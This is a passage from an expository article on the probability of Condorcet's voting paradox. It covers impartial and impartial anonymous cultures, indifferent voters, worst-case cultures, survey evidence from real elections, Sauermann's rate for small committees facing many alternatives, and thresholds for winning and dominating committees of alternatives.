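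A cycle through every alternative also does not require a very cyclic set of margins. If majorities follow a ranking in every contest except that the last alternative beats the first, one cycle contains all the alternatives. With 100 alternatives, this exception is only one of 4,950 contests.

The same trade-off between probability and number appears with four alternatives. Each of the 24 possible rankings has probability 0.031. Each of the 8 tournaments with a winner above a cycle has probability 0.011, and each of the 24 tournaments with a cycle through all four alternatives has probability 0.004. Cycles through all four are still more common in total than cycles below a winner, because three times as many tournaments contain them.

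Harrison-Trainor measures how close a tournament is to a ranking by squaring each alternative's number of wins and adding the squares. A ranking of four alternatives scores 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, a winner above a cycle scores 12, and a cycle through all four scores 10. Harrison-Trainor conjectures that in a large electorate a higher-scoring tournament is always more likely than a lower-scoring one, and calculations confirm this for up to five alternatives. With five, each ranking is about 76 times as likely as each of the most balanced tournaments, in which every alternative wins twice. More than half of the 1,024 tournaments on five alternatives have a cycle through all five, but their combined probability is only 10 per cent.

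This advantage for rankings depends on some contests having clear margins. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) proves that when every contest under impartial culture is almost tied, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls much faster as alternatives are added. Near a tie, the probability density is almost the same for every pattern of results, so all tournaments become about equally likely. With three alternatives, the probability of a cycle rises from 8.8 to about 25 per cent, the same as if a separate coin toss decided each contest.

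## What other assumptions about voters do to the probability, 1967 to 2022

The figure of 8.77 per cent depends on all six rankings being exactly equally likely. In 1967 the economists Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent raised the probability of one ranking slightly and lowered all the others by equal amounts. Gehrlein reports that, in a large electorate, this change made majority voting much more likely to rank every alternative.

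Suppose a voter holds ABC with probability 17.5 per cent and each of the other five rankings with probability 16.5 per cent. The three rankings with A above B then add up to 50.5 per cent, and so do those with B above C and those with A above C. Each voter adds an average of 0.01 votes to A's margin over B, so with n voters the average margin is n/100. The margin's standard deviation is still about √n. With 100 voters, the average margin is one vote and the standard deviation is ten, so the bias hardly matters. With a million voters, the average margin is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, so B almost never beats A.

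A bias of the same size can also make a cycle almost certain. Let ABC, BCA and CAB each have a probability half a percentage point above one sixth, and let the other three rankings each have a probability half a point below it. Each comparison is again 50.5 to 49.5, but the culture now favours A over B, B over C and C over A. (Writers on the subject call a set of probabilities for the rankings a culture.) The normal approximation gives these probabilities of a cycle:

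| Voters (about) | Average margin | Standard deviation | ABC slightly likelier | ABC, BCA and CAB slightly likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 7.1% | 55.1% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 200 | 1.8% | 93.2% |
| 90,000 | 900 | 300 | 0.1% | 99.6% |

An electorate of 1,000 can barely reveal the first bias, while an electorate of 90,000 almost always follows it.

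### Which biases lead to cycles

In 1971, May adapted the normal approximation to three alternatives with any probabilities for the rankings, by centring each of A's two margins on its own average. According to Gehrlein, the error is of order 1/n. As n grows, even a small bias makes the average margin outgrow the chance variation, so only the direction of each bias matters. The limiting probability that A is the Condorcet winner is one of the following, where r is the correlation between a voter's scores for A against B and for A against C.

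| | Culture favours A over C | A and C balanced | Culture favours C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture favours A over B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B balanced | 1/2 | 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π) | 0 |
| Culture favours B over A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no pair is exactly balanced, every entry that applies is 0 or 1, so a large electorate either almost always has a Condorcet winner or almost never does. An intermediate probability requires a balanced pair, but a balanced pair does not guarantee one. If A and B are balanced and both are favoured over C, each wins half the time, so there is always a winner. If the culture instead favours A over C and C over B, A wins half the time, and the other half of the time B beats A and completes a cycle. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari extended the method to any number of alternatives. The results of biased contests become certain in the limit, so the calculation reduces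 to an orthant probability for the balanced ones.

List and Robert Goodin extended Condorcet's jury theorem to more than two options. In their model, one option is correct and each voter is at least slightly more likely to favour it than any other, so the correct option becomes ever more likely to be the Condorcet winner as the number of voters grows. Under impartial culture, adding voters makes a Condorcet winner less likely. In *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, List (2001) asked how far the probabilities must depart from equality to reverse that effect, and found that any systematic departure is enough for three options if the electorate is large enough.

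The argument uses a rule that List credits to Nicholas Miller. A voter who ranks the candidates ABC and a voter who ranks them CBA cancel out in every comparison, so only the surplus of one ranking over its reverse matters. The three surpluses are ABC over CBA, BCA over ACB, and CAB over BAC. For an odd number of voters, a cycle occurs exactly when all three surpluses have the same sign and none is as large as the other two together. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, the surpluses are 15, 17 and 8. All are positive and the largest, 17, is less than 15 + 8, so there is a cycle.

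By the law of large numbers, the shares of voters holding each ranking approach the probabilities in the culture as the number of voters grows. The chance of a cycle therefore tends to 1 if those probabilities strictly satisfy Miller's conditions, and to 0 if they strictly violate any one of them. Both kinds of culture exist arbitrarily close to impartial culture, which List calls "a rather unstable limiting case". List also argues that the conditions for a cycle are harder to meet than those for avoiding one, and that the scarcity of observed cycles suggests real electorates seldom meet them.

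Under impartial culture, the numbers of voters holding each of the six rankings differ only by chance. In a large electorate, these differences are equally likely to point in any direction in the space of possible changes to the six shares, and the majority results depend only on that direction. Since a cycle has probability 8.77 per cent, 8.77 per cent of the directions must produce one. A small bias in a randomly chosen direction will therefore lead to a cycle 8.77 per cent of the time and to a Condorcet winner otherwise.

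When the culture is not cyclic, the probability of a cycle falls quickly once the bias outweighs the chance variation. For example, if each voter has a 50.5 per cent chance of preferring A to B, the probability that B beats A is at most e^(−n/20,000), or about 2 in 10²² for a million voters. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, proved a general version in which voters need not share the same probabilities. An adversary trying to produce a cycle chooses each voter's distribution from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. For a fixed number of alternatives and under mild conditions, the highest probability the adversary can achieve either falls exponentially as the number of voters grows or does not fall to zero. If the permitted set includes the uniform distribution, the adversary can always choose impartial culture, so this probability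 does not fall to zero.

### Equally likely totals

The main alternative to impartial culture is impartial anonymous culture, which makes every way of dividing n voters among the rankings equally likely, regardless of who holds which ranking. It therefore gives more weight to one-sided electorates than impartial culture, which makes every profile equally likely.

With three voters and three alternatives, there are 56 equally likely sets of totals. Unanimity for ABC has probability 1/56, compared with 1/216 under impartial culture. Only two sets produce a cycle: one voter each for ABC, BCA and CAB, or one each for ACB, CBA and BAC. The paradox probability is 2/56, or 3.6 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent under impartial culture. The voters are no longer independent, since any two of them agree on the whole ranking with probability 2/7 rather than 1/6.

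Gehrlein and Fishburn found in 1976 that for three alternatives and an odd number of voters the probability of a Condorcet winner under this model is

15(n + 3)²/[16(n + 2)(n + 4)].

This is 27/28 for three voters and 20/21 for five. It approaches 15/16, so the paradox probability tends to 1/16, or 6.25 per cent.

Miller's rule gives a short derivation of the limit. In a large electorate, the six shares behave like six independent exponential variables divided by their sum. The difference between two such variables is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size is again exponential. The three surpluses therefore have the same sign with probability 1/4. Each surplus is larger in size than the other two combined with probability 1/4. At most one can be, so the probability that none is equals 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The limit is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

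Buckley (1975), in *A note on unconditional probabilities and the voter's paradox*, proposed averaging the paradox probability over all possible cultures, treating them as equally likely. Gehrlein later proved that for three alternatives this average equals the probability under impartial anonymous culture for every n. In a large electorate almost every culture gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the average, 1/16, is the proportion of cultures that are cyclic. Under impartial culture, the culture is known, and 8.77 per cent is the chance that a large electorate drawn from it has a cycle.

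Gehrlein's survey also applies May's relation between three and four alternatives to this model, which would double the limit to 1/8. That appears to be a mistake. With four alternatives, every set of 24 totals is equally likely, but deleting D merges the rankings four at a time, and the six merged totals tend to be more nearly equal than in the three-alternative model. With three voters, 128 of the 2,600 sets of totals have a cycle among A, B and C, which is 4.9 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent in the three-alternative model. In a large electorate the figure is 331/4096, or 8.1 per cent. The proof of May's relation by counting three-way cycles still works with this figure, and doubling it gives a paradox probability of 331/2048, or 16.2 per cent, for four alternatives. Impartial culture gives 17.5 per cent, so the gap between the two models is much narrower than with three alternatives.

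### Indifferent voters

Strict rankings leave out voters who consider two alternatives equally good. A ranking that allows ties is called a weak order. Three alternatives have 13 weak orders: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one in which all three are tied. Making all 13 equally likely lowers the probability of a Condorcet winner in a small committee and raises it in a large electorate.

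For three voters, Maassen and Bezembinder found a Condorcet winner in 1,458 of the 2,197 possible profiles of weak orders (rankings that allow ties), a probability of 0.664, compared with 0.944 for strict rankings. Tied contests account for the drop. Even with one voter, only 9 of the 13 weak orders produce a winner, because the other four have no single favourite.

In a large electorate, ties between alternatives become rare, and only the effect on cycles remains. In 1995, Bradford Jones and colleagues simulated elections with weak orders and estimated a paradox probability of 0.056 for 1,000,001 voters and three alternatives. Tsetlin and colleagues compare this with 0.088 for strict rankings. The formulas for large electorates that Fishburn and Gehrlein published in 1980 give a limit of 0.0535.

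The reduction comes from voters who tie two of the three alternatives. A voter who ties B and C ranks A above both or below both, and so changes A's margins over B and C by the same amount. A voter who ties A and B adds nothing to the margin between them. Together these voters raise the correlation between A's two margins from 1/3 to 2/5. If every voter tied exactly one pair, the correlation would be 1/2 and the limiting probability of a cycle would be zero.

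### Is impartial culture the worst case?

Apart from the cyclic bias, each of these changes makes the paradox less likely in a large electorate. This fits Gehrlein and Lepelley's defence of impartial culture as a model that exaggerates the risk. Gehrlein had already argued more generally in 2002, in a passage Sauermann quotes, that the paradox should be most likely "when voters' preferences are closest to being balanced between all pairs of candidates", and that this "does seem to be a generally valid claim".

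There was good evidence for it among cultures that are balanced. With strict rankings of three alternatives, every pair is balanced only if each ranking is as likely as its reverse, which Gehrlein calls the dual culture condition. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a voter ranks A, B and C second. The formula for large electorates in Gehrlein's survey then simplifies to

paradox probability = [arcsin(√a) + arcsin(√b) + arcsin(√c)]/π − 1/2.

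When a, b and c are all 1/3, the probability of a cycle is Guilbaud's 0.0877, which Gehrlein proved is the maximum. With 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 it falls to 1/12, or about 0.083. With 1/2, 1/2 and 0 it is zero, because every voter ranks C first or last.

Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman extended this result in 2003 to cultures that may be unbalanced and voters who may be indifferent. Their theorem covers three alternatives and an electorate that grows without limit, and it requires the culture's weak majority preference to be transitive. Transitivity means that, however the alternatives are labelled A, B and C, if at least as many people prefer A to B as prefer B to A, and the same is true of B against C, it is also true of A against C. Among all such cultures, impartial culture gives the highest limiting probability of a cycle. Adding voters who are indifferent between all three alternatives does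 not change this probability, since they affect no margin.

The first half of the proof shows that a transitive culture can produce cycles in the limit only if every pair is balanced. Suppose that the culture strictly favours A over B. A cycle in a very large electorate must then have A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each of the last two results has a positive limiting probability only if the culture does not favour the losing side, so B must be at least level with C, and C at least level with A. By transitivity, B is then at least level with A, which contradicts the assumption that the culture favours A over B.

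The second half compares the balanced cultures. Allowing ties gives 13 probabilities with four constraints, so Tsetlin and colleagues had to find a maximum over nine variables. They conjectured that the result also holds for more than three alternatives, partly because they expected the culture most likely to produce cycles overall to also be the most likely to produce them in each set of three. The theorem implies that impartial culture maximises the expected number of three-way cycles among transitive cultures. But another culture could produce fewer cycles on average and still have more elections with at least one cycle, so this argument does not settle the conjecture.

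The condition of an unlimited electorate is also essential, as their example shows. In it, each voter holds the ranking ABC with probability slightly over 1/2, and BCA and CAB with equal probabilities slightly under 1/4. About three quarters of voters prefer A to B, three quarters prefer B to C, and just over half prefer A to C, so the culture is transitive. With 101 voters, A almost certainly beats B and B almost certainly beats C. But if the probability of ABC is only barely above 1/2, C beats A almost half the time, creating a cycle. Even with three voters, the probability of a cycle is close to 3/16, more than three times the 1/18 under impartial culture. It approaches zero only when the electorate is large enough for A to beat C reliably.

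### The true minimum

Sauermann's 2022 paper gives the lowest possible probability of a Condorcet winner for every number of alternatives m and every odd number of voters, assuming only that all voters draw their rankings independently from the same culture. The probability is lowest when the culture contains only the m rotations of a single ranking, each with probability 1/m. For four alternatives, these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

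When three voters each draw one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random, there are 27 equally likely profiles. In six of them all three voters have different rankings, which produces a cycle. In the other 21 at least two voters share a ranking, and their first choice is the Condorcet winner. The probability of a Condorcet winner is therefore 21/27 = 7/9, compared with 17/18 under impartial culture. This makes the paradox four times as likely, at 22.2 per cent instead of 5.6.

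The general formula follows from the same idea. In the rotations, the alternative just before A in the circle stands above A on every ballot except the one that begins with A. To beat it, A needs a majority of first places. Each voter ranks A first with probability 1/m, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is

m × Pr(at least (n + 1)/2 of the n voters rank A first).

No culture can give a lower probability of a Condorcet winner, because an alternative with a majority of first places is always a Condorcet winner. If x is the probability that a voter ranks A first, the chance that A gets such a majority depends only on x and the number of voters, n. For three voters it is 3x² − 2x³. The first-place probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1, and the sum of the alternatives' chances of a majority is smallest when those probabilities are equal. This last step is hard to prove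 because the function is convex only for x below 1/2. The standard inequality for convex functions therefore does not cover every case, and Sauermann needs several lemmas.

For three alternatives, the difference from impartial culture grows quickly with the electorate.

| Voters | Condorcet winner, impartial culture | Condorcet winner, rotations only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17/18 = 0.944 | 7/9 = 0.778 |
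| 5 | 67/72 = 0.931 | 17/27 = 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.925 | 379/729 = 0.520 |
| 101 | 0.913 | 0.0008 |

The gap also widens with more alternatives. With three voters and m alternatives, the minimum is 3/m − 2/m², which is 0.28 for ten alternatives and 0.03 for a hundred, compared with 0.68 and 0.26 under impartial culture. For larger committees, the minimum falls even faster as m grows, roughly as 10/m² with five voters. The probability under impartial culture still declines much more slowly, at a rate Sauermann also found.

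Parts of this were known earlier. Garman and Kamien noticed in 1968 that some cultures produce more cycles than impartial culture in a large electorate, and proposed calling them "antagonistic". Buckley proved the minimum for three voters and three alternatives in 1975. In 1980 Raphael Gillett conjectured from simulations that the rotations give the minimum for three alternatives and any number of voters. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari announced a proof of Gillett's conjecture in 2005, and an extension to any number of alternatives and voters, although Sauermann writes that nobody had determined the minimum in general.

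The rotations refute Gehrlein's general claim because their pairwise preferences are far from balanced. With three alternatives, two thirds of voters on average prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The alternatives are symmetric in this culture, but each usually beats one rival and loses to the other. With m alternatives, a voter prefers each one to the next in the circle with probability (m − 1)/m, so the imbalance grows as m increases.

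Cyclic cultures do not refute the 2003 theorem, which applies only to transitive cultures. Tsetlin and colleagues had excluded them as a "degenerate case" that assumes the paradox from the start. The exclusion matters more than that phrase suggests. Some cyclic cultures are extreme, such as the rotations, but others are arbitrarily close to impartial culture, and each of these makes a cycle almost certain in a large enough electorate. Impartial culture can therefore be treated as an upper bound on the probability of the paradox only when there is already reason to think that the population's own majorities are transitive.

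### Observed frequencies

Evidence from elections suggests that cycles are rare in practice. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used voter surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,700 respondents each on average. They converted respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale into rankings, allowing ties. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did so in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

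Impartial culture would predict about 22 such cycles even if each election had only three alternatives. The contrast is sharper for sets of three alternatives, where Barbaro and Kurella found 5 cycles among 8,099 sets (0.06 per cent) and impartial culture would predict about 710.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the result mainly to ideology. Respondents tended to give lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left–right scale, and of any three parties, they seldom ranked the middle one last. This can prevent cycles even when margins are narrow. In the Dutch election of 2017, the liberal party D66 led the conservative VVD by 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. The only strict ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, and just 50 respondents held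 it. Barbaro and Kurella also found that the existence of a Condorcet winner was robust to random resampling.

Surveys of parties provide little evidence about legislatures, where members can add alternatives by proposing amendments. Gehrlein describes a study in which Bruce Bowen used roll-call votes to estimate senators' rankings for 111 amended bills in the US Senate. For 13 of the bills, the estimated probability that there was no Condorcet winner differed significantly from zero. Such estimates depend heavily on the method used to reconstruct the rankings. For the Wheat Act of 1960, Bowen put the probability at 0.94, while Weisberg and Niemi used a more elaborate model and put it at 0.20.

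## The rate for a fixed number of voters, 2002 to 2026

For three voters and a large number of candidates, m, May's 1971 formula puts the probability of a Condorcet winner at about π^1.5/(2√m). For five or more voters, nobody knew even which power of m described how the probability falls as candidates are added.

The exact tables were little help in finding the rate, because short lists of alternatives understate the power by an amount that the tables don't show. In Gehrlein's table for five voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls from 0.465 with 17 alternatives to 0.379 with 25, about as fast as 1/m^0.53. The same calculation for three voters gives a power of 0.40, although May had proved that the true power is 0.5. In hindsight, the power for five voters had to lie between 1/2 and 1, because Kim and Shin's theorem places the probability between the values for three voters and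 for a very large electorate. Sauermann (2022) proved in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* that it is 2/3, and also proved the power for every other odd electorate.

### Independent scores

Sauermann's proof relies on a way of generating random rankings that Maassen and Bezembinder published in 2002 for a different purpose, simulating voters who may be indifferent between alternatives. Earlier researchers had listed every possible weak order (a ranking that allows ties) and picked from the list, which is feasible only up to about 15 alternatives. Maassen and Bezembinder instead had each voter draw a maximum score from a suitable distribution, give every alternative a random whole-number score up to that maximum, and rank the alternatives by score. They proved that this makes all weak orders equally likely.

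Random real scores between 0 and 1, which rule out ties, give the version that Kim and Shin later used to prove Kelly's conjectures. As in their proof, A's contests are independent once its scores from the n voters, x₁ to xₙ, are fixed. If S is the probability that A then beats a given rival,

P(m, n) = m ∫…∫ S(x₁, …, xₙ)ᵐ⁻¹ dx₁…dxₙ, with each x from 0 to 1.

For three voters with scores x, y and z, A needs at least two of the three votes, which gives

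S = xy + xz + yz − 2xyz.

For five voters, S = T₃ − 3T₄ + 6T₅, where Tⱼ is the sum of all products of j different scores.

In this integral, m appears only as a factor and in an exponent. Adding an alternative raises the power of S without changing S, whereas it added new terms to the older sums. But S grows with the number of voters, from 16 terms for five voters to 1,024 for eleven. Maassen and Bezembinder noted that long lists of alternatives were now "within reach", and they used the integral to check that P(m, 3) goes to zero. They did not work out a rate for larger committees. Sauermann, who does not cite them, began from the same integral twenty years later.

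### Sauermann's theorem

Sauermann's example is a group of friends choosing a holiday rental from a website, where the voters are few and the options many. Write the number of voters as 2k − 1, so that k votes are the smallest majority. The theorem states that for fixed k, as m grows,

P(m, 2k − 1) = Cₖ/m^((k−1)/k) + an error of order (ln m)^(1/k)/m.

The constant is an integral over 2k − 1 variables:

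Cₖ = ∫…∫ exp(−σₖ(z₁, …, z₂ₖ₋₁)) dz₁…dz₂ₖ₋₁, over all positive z.

Here σₖ is the k-th elementary symmetric polynomial, the sum of all products of k distinct variables. For three voters it is ab + ac + bc, and the integral gives May's constant, C₂ = π^1.5/2. For five voters it has ten terms, each a product of three variables.

| Voters | k | Power of m | Growth of the list that halves the probability |
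|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 4.00 times |
| 5 | 3 | 2/3 | 2.83 times |
| 7 | 4 | 3/4 | 2.52 times |
| 101 | 51 | 50/51 | 2.03 times |

For n voters, the power is (n − 1)/(n + 1). It rises towards 1 as n grows, which agrees with the limit for a very large electorate, where the probability falls like 1/m up to a logarithmic factor.

### Where the power comes from

As in the three-voter calculation, let xᵢ now be 1 minus A's score from voter i, so that voter i ranks a given rival above A with probability xᵢ. Let Q be the probability that at least k voters rank the rival above A, in which case the rival beats A.

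For any set of k voters, the probability that they all prefer the rival is the product of their x's. Adding these products over all sets of k voters gives σₖ. This sum exceeds Q because it counts a rival ranked above A on k + 1 ballots k + 1 times. When the x's are small, such rivals are rare compared with those ranked above A on exactly k ballots, so Q is close to σₖ.

A has to beat all m − 1 rivals, so Q can't be much larger than 1/m. Each term of σₖ is a product of k of the x's, so the x's must typically be about m^(−1/k). This means A has to be in roughly the top fraction m^(−1/k) of each of the 2k − 1 rankings. The probability of that is m^(−(2k−1)/k), and multiplying by the number of alternatives, m, gives m^(−(k−1)/k).

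With 1,000 alternatives and five voters, for example, A needs to be in about the top tenth of every ranking. The probability of this for a given alternative is 1/100,000, so the expected number of such alternatives is 0.01. The actual probability of a winner is about four times as high, partly because a very high place with one voter can make up for a lower place with another. The cut-off is the top 3 per cent for three voters and the top 18 per cent for seven. With more voters, A can place lower on each ballot but has to meet the cut-off on more ballots, and the net effect is that a winner is less likely.

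To prove this estimate, Sauermann first sets aside all scores for which Q is above 2 ln m/(m − 1). For those scores, A beats all its rivals with probability at most 1/m², so they contribute at most 1/m even after multiplication by m. For the remaining scores, Q is small, so (1 − Q)ᵐ⁻¹ is close to exp(−mQ).

The next step is to replace Q by σₖ. Bonferroni's inequality bounds the double counting by the probability that two different sets of k voters both prefer the rival. Two such sets contain at least k + 1 voters between them, so every term in this bound has at least one extra factor of x. The relative error is therefore at most of order ((ln m)/m)^(1/k). The logarithm in the theorem comes from this error and enters only the upper bound. Sauermann's lower bound has an error of order 1/m.

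The final step is to substitute xᵢ = zᵢ/m^(1/k). Every term of σₖ has k factors, so m × σₖ(x) becomes σₖ(z), and m disappears from the exponential. The change of variables also contributes a factor m^(−1/k) for each of the 2k − 1 variables. Multiplied by the m in front, these factors again give m^(−(k−1)/k), and the remaining integral is Cₖ.

Sauermann shows that this integral is finite, even though the integrand stays at 1 along some directions that run to infinity. This happens because σₖ is zero whenever k of the variables are zero, however large the others are. The integral is still finite because the region around these directions narrows fast enough. If one variable has a large value t, the other 2k − 2 must be about t^(−1/(k−1)) or smaller to stay in this region. That leaves them a volume of order 1/t², and the integral of 1/t² out to infinity is finite.

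Her proof by induction also gives an explicit bound, Cₖ ≤ ((2k − 1)!)². The bound is 36 for three voters and 14,400 for five, far above the true values. Integrating over two of the variables by hand and the rest numerically gives C₃ ≈ 4.28 for five voters, compared with 2.78 for three and exactly 1 for one.

### How long the list has to be

Putting these constants into the formula allows a comparison with the exact values.

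| Alternatives (m) | Three voters, exact | 2.784/√m | Five voters, exact | 4.284/m^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.840 | 1.245 | 0.800 | 1.465 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.880 | 0.603 | 0.923 |
| 17 | 0.555 | 0.675 | 0.465 | 0.648 |
| 25 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.379 | 0.501 |

The formula is less accurate for five voters than for three. With 25 alternatives, its result is 32 per cent too high for five voters and 17 per cent too high for three. For up to 13 alternatives, it also wrongly gives a higher probability of a winner with five voters than with three.

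The two simplifications that spoil May's formula for short lists are also at work here, and correcting for both in the same way gives

P(m, 5) ≈ 4.28/m^(2/3) − 2.9/m.

For 25 alternatives this is 0.385, close to the exact 0.379. The correction is of order 1/m, so the logarithm in Sauermann's error term probably comes from the method of proof. Relative to the main term, the correction shrinks only like 1/m^(1/3), so it falls to 1 per cent at about 300,000 alternatives, compared with 5,000 for three voters.

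For 101 voters, the theorem has no practical use. Replacing Q by σₖ works only if hardly any rivals rank above A on more than 51 ballots. Even when A's shortfall with every voter is 0.002, σ₅₁ is about 10 per cent larger than Q. The list would need about 10¹⁰⁸ alternatives for shortfalls of that size to be typical of a Condorcet winner.

For any realistic list of alternatives, the limit for a very large electorate describes a committee of that size much better. With 25 alternatives, Gehrlein's approximation for 49 voters is 0.281, only 4 per cent above that limit. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (Pittel, 2025) uses the same integral over scores for large electorates, but replaces the probability of beating one rival with a normal approximation. The argument applies when the number of voters grows faster than the fourth power of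 the number of alternatives, so it does not cover the small committees in Sauermann's theorem.

Sauermann treats only odd electorates, but the argument also works for even ones and gives a different power of m. When the number of voters n is even, a rival can stop A by tying, so only n/2 voters need to prefer the rival. The shortfalls must then be about m^(−2/n). All n of them are that small with probability of order 1/m², and multiplying by m gives order 1/m for every even n.

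For two voters the probability is exactly 1/m, since both must have the same first choice. For four voters, the integral of exp(−σ₂) over four variables gives a constant of 1.17. Maassen and Bezembinder's exact probabilities for four voters, multiplied by m, are 1.38 for five alternatives and 1.39 for both seven and ten. The probabilities are therefore already nearly proportional to 1/m, but the products have not yet fallen toward 1.17.

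The relative difference between odd and even numbers of voters therefore grows with the number of alternatives. With ten alternatives, a Condorcet winner is about four times as likely with five voters as with four. With 1,000 alternatives, the approximations give 4 per cent for five voters and 0.12 per cent for four, a ratio of more than 30.

### Committees of alternatives

A small group of voters will almost never find a single winner on a very long list, but one could look instead for a shortlist that beats everything left off it. In *Winning in the Limit*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how often such a shortlist exists under impartial culture. They call it a committee, though its members are alternatives, not voters. Let s be the number of members (k in their paper).

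There are two ways for a committee to beat an outsider, and both depend on a required share of the vote, α:

- A committee is α-winning if, against every outsider, at least a share α of the voters prefer some member of the committee. Different voters may have different members in mind.
- A committee is α-dominating if, for every outsider, there is one member whom at least a share α of the voters prefer to that outsider.

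Suppose a committee of A and B faces two outsiders, X and Y. If 30 per cent of voters prefer only A to X and another 30 per cent prefer only B to X, the committee has 60 per cent against X in the first sense but only 30 per cent in the second. An α-dominating committee can rely on a different member against each outsider, so A may do best against X and B against Y. For a committee with only one member, the two definitions are the same.

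Lin and colleagues found a sharp threshold for each type of committee. If the number of voters is fixed but large enough, then as the list grows without limit, the probability that an α-winning committee of size s exists approaches 1 when α is below 1 − 1/s and 0 when α is above it. For α-dominating committees, the threshold is 1/2 − 1/(2s). The number of voters needed depends on s and on how close α is to the threshold. The theorems do not cover the case where α equals the threshold.

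The order of the limits matters. Lin and colleagues also give thresholds for a fixed list and an electorate that grows without limit, and the next table compares the two sets.

| Committee size (s) | Winning, very long list | Winning, very large electorate | Dominating, very long list | Dominating, very large electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 25% | 50% |
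| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 45% | 50% |

If a bare majority is required and its voters may prefer different members of the committee, a committee of three is enough in either limit. If they must all prefer the same member, no committee size s is enough when the list of candidates is very long, because the threshold stays below one half for every s.

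### What this adds about single winners

The first row concerns single alternatives. In a very large electorate with a short list, every contest is close to a tie, so any given alternative gets at least 49 per cent against every rival. With a fixed number of voters and a very long list, a given alternative usually fails to get even a small positive share against at least one rival.

Lin and colleagues prove a strong form of this. An alternative that some voter ranks first always gets at least that voter's vote in every contest. As the list grows, however, the probability that some alternative gets at least two votes in every contest goes to zero. With 100 voters and a long enough list, every alternative therefore almost certainly faces some rival that at least 99 voters prefer. May's theorem shows only that every alternative fails to win a majority against some rival.

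The proof again fixes A's scores. A rival holds A to at most one vote if it ranks above A on every ballot except perhaps one. A can avoid all such rivals only if the product of its n shortfalls is at most about m^(−n/(n−1)), up to logarithmic factors. The probability that a product of n random numbers is that small is also about m^(−n/(n−1)), up to logarithmic factors. The expected number of alternatives that avoid all such rivals is therefore at most about m^(−1/(n−1)), which goes to zero as m grows.

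Sauermann's scaling argument gives the same power and extends to other requirements. Suppose that A needs at least q of the n votes against every rival, where q is at least 2. A rival then stops A by standing above it on n − q + 1 ballots, so the shortfalls must be about m^(−1/(n−q+1)), and the expected number of successful alternatives falls like

1/m^((q−1)/(n−q+1)).

For a majority of 2k − 1 voters, q = k and the power is (k − 1)/k. For unanimity, q = n and the power is n − 1, which is right because all n voters must then share the same first choice. When two votes are enough, q = 2 and the power is 1/(n − 1), so with 101 voters the estimate halves only when the list becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times as long.

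This limits how far the thresholds apply in practice. Lin and colleagues mention recommender systems and the training of language models on human feedback as settings with many more candidates than voters. But the result about single alternatives requires the number of candidates to be exponential in the number of voters, and a few thousand items are far too few when a few dozen people rate them.

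### Why the thresholds are where they are

The result about two votes also explains why α can't exceed 1 − 1/s for an α-winning committee of s alternatives. Some member C of the committee is the favourite member of at least n/s voters, so the other voters are at most a share 1 − 1/s of the electorate. If the committee has more support than that against every outsider, some of it must come from voters whose favourite member is C, and those voters must prefer C to the outsider. Once n is large enough, C then gets at least two votes in every contest, which almost never happens when there are many alternatives.

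To show that a committee can get arbitrarily close to the threshold, Lin and colleagues divide the voters into s equal groups and form the committee from the alternative with the highest total score in each group. On a long list, each chosen alternative is very near the top for everyone in its group, with shortfalls of about m^(−s/n). To defeat the committee, an outsider must be ranked above every member by more than a share 1 − α of the voters. It therefore needs equally small shortfalls with all those voters, which happens with probability about m^(−s(1−α)). When α is below 1 − 1/s, this probability is smaller than 1/m, so the list probably contains no such outsider.

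For α-dominating committees, the upper limit comes from an imaginary opponent. For each voter separately, give this opponent the score of a randomly chosen member of the committee. Against any one member, it copies that member's own score about 1/s of the time. When it copies someone else's, it scores higher about half the time on average. A real alternative with slightly better scores than the copy would therefore beat each member with a share of about

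1/s + (1/2)(1 − 1/s) = 1/2 + 1/(2s).

Choosing every member with the same probability guarantees this only on average over the members. Lin and colleagues use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that some choice of probabilities guarantees it against every member at once. They then prove that a long list contains a real alternative that outscores the imaginary one with all but at most one voter. This leaves each member with a share of about 1/2 − 1/(2s).

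A committee that reaches this share closely resembles the rotations that make a Condorcet winner least likely. With the voters again in s groups, the first member ranks highest in the first group, a little lower in the second, and so on, while the second member follows the same pattern starting from the second group. In every group, the members range from very high to unremarkable. To beat every member in every group, an outsider would need better scores than any on the list. On an average ballot, even the best outsiders lose to about (s − 1)/2 of the s members, so at least one member must get about (s − 1)/(2s) of the votes against them, which is the threshold.

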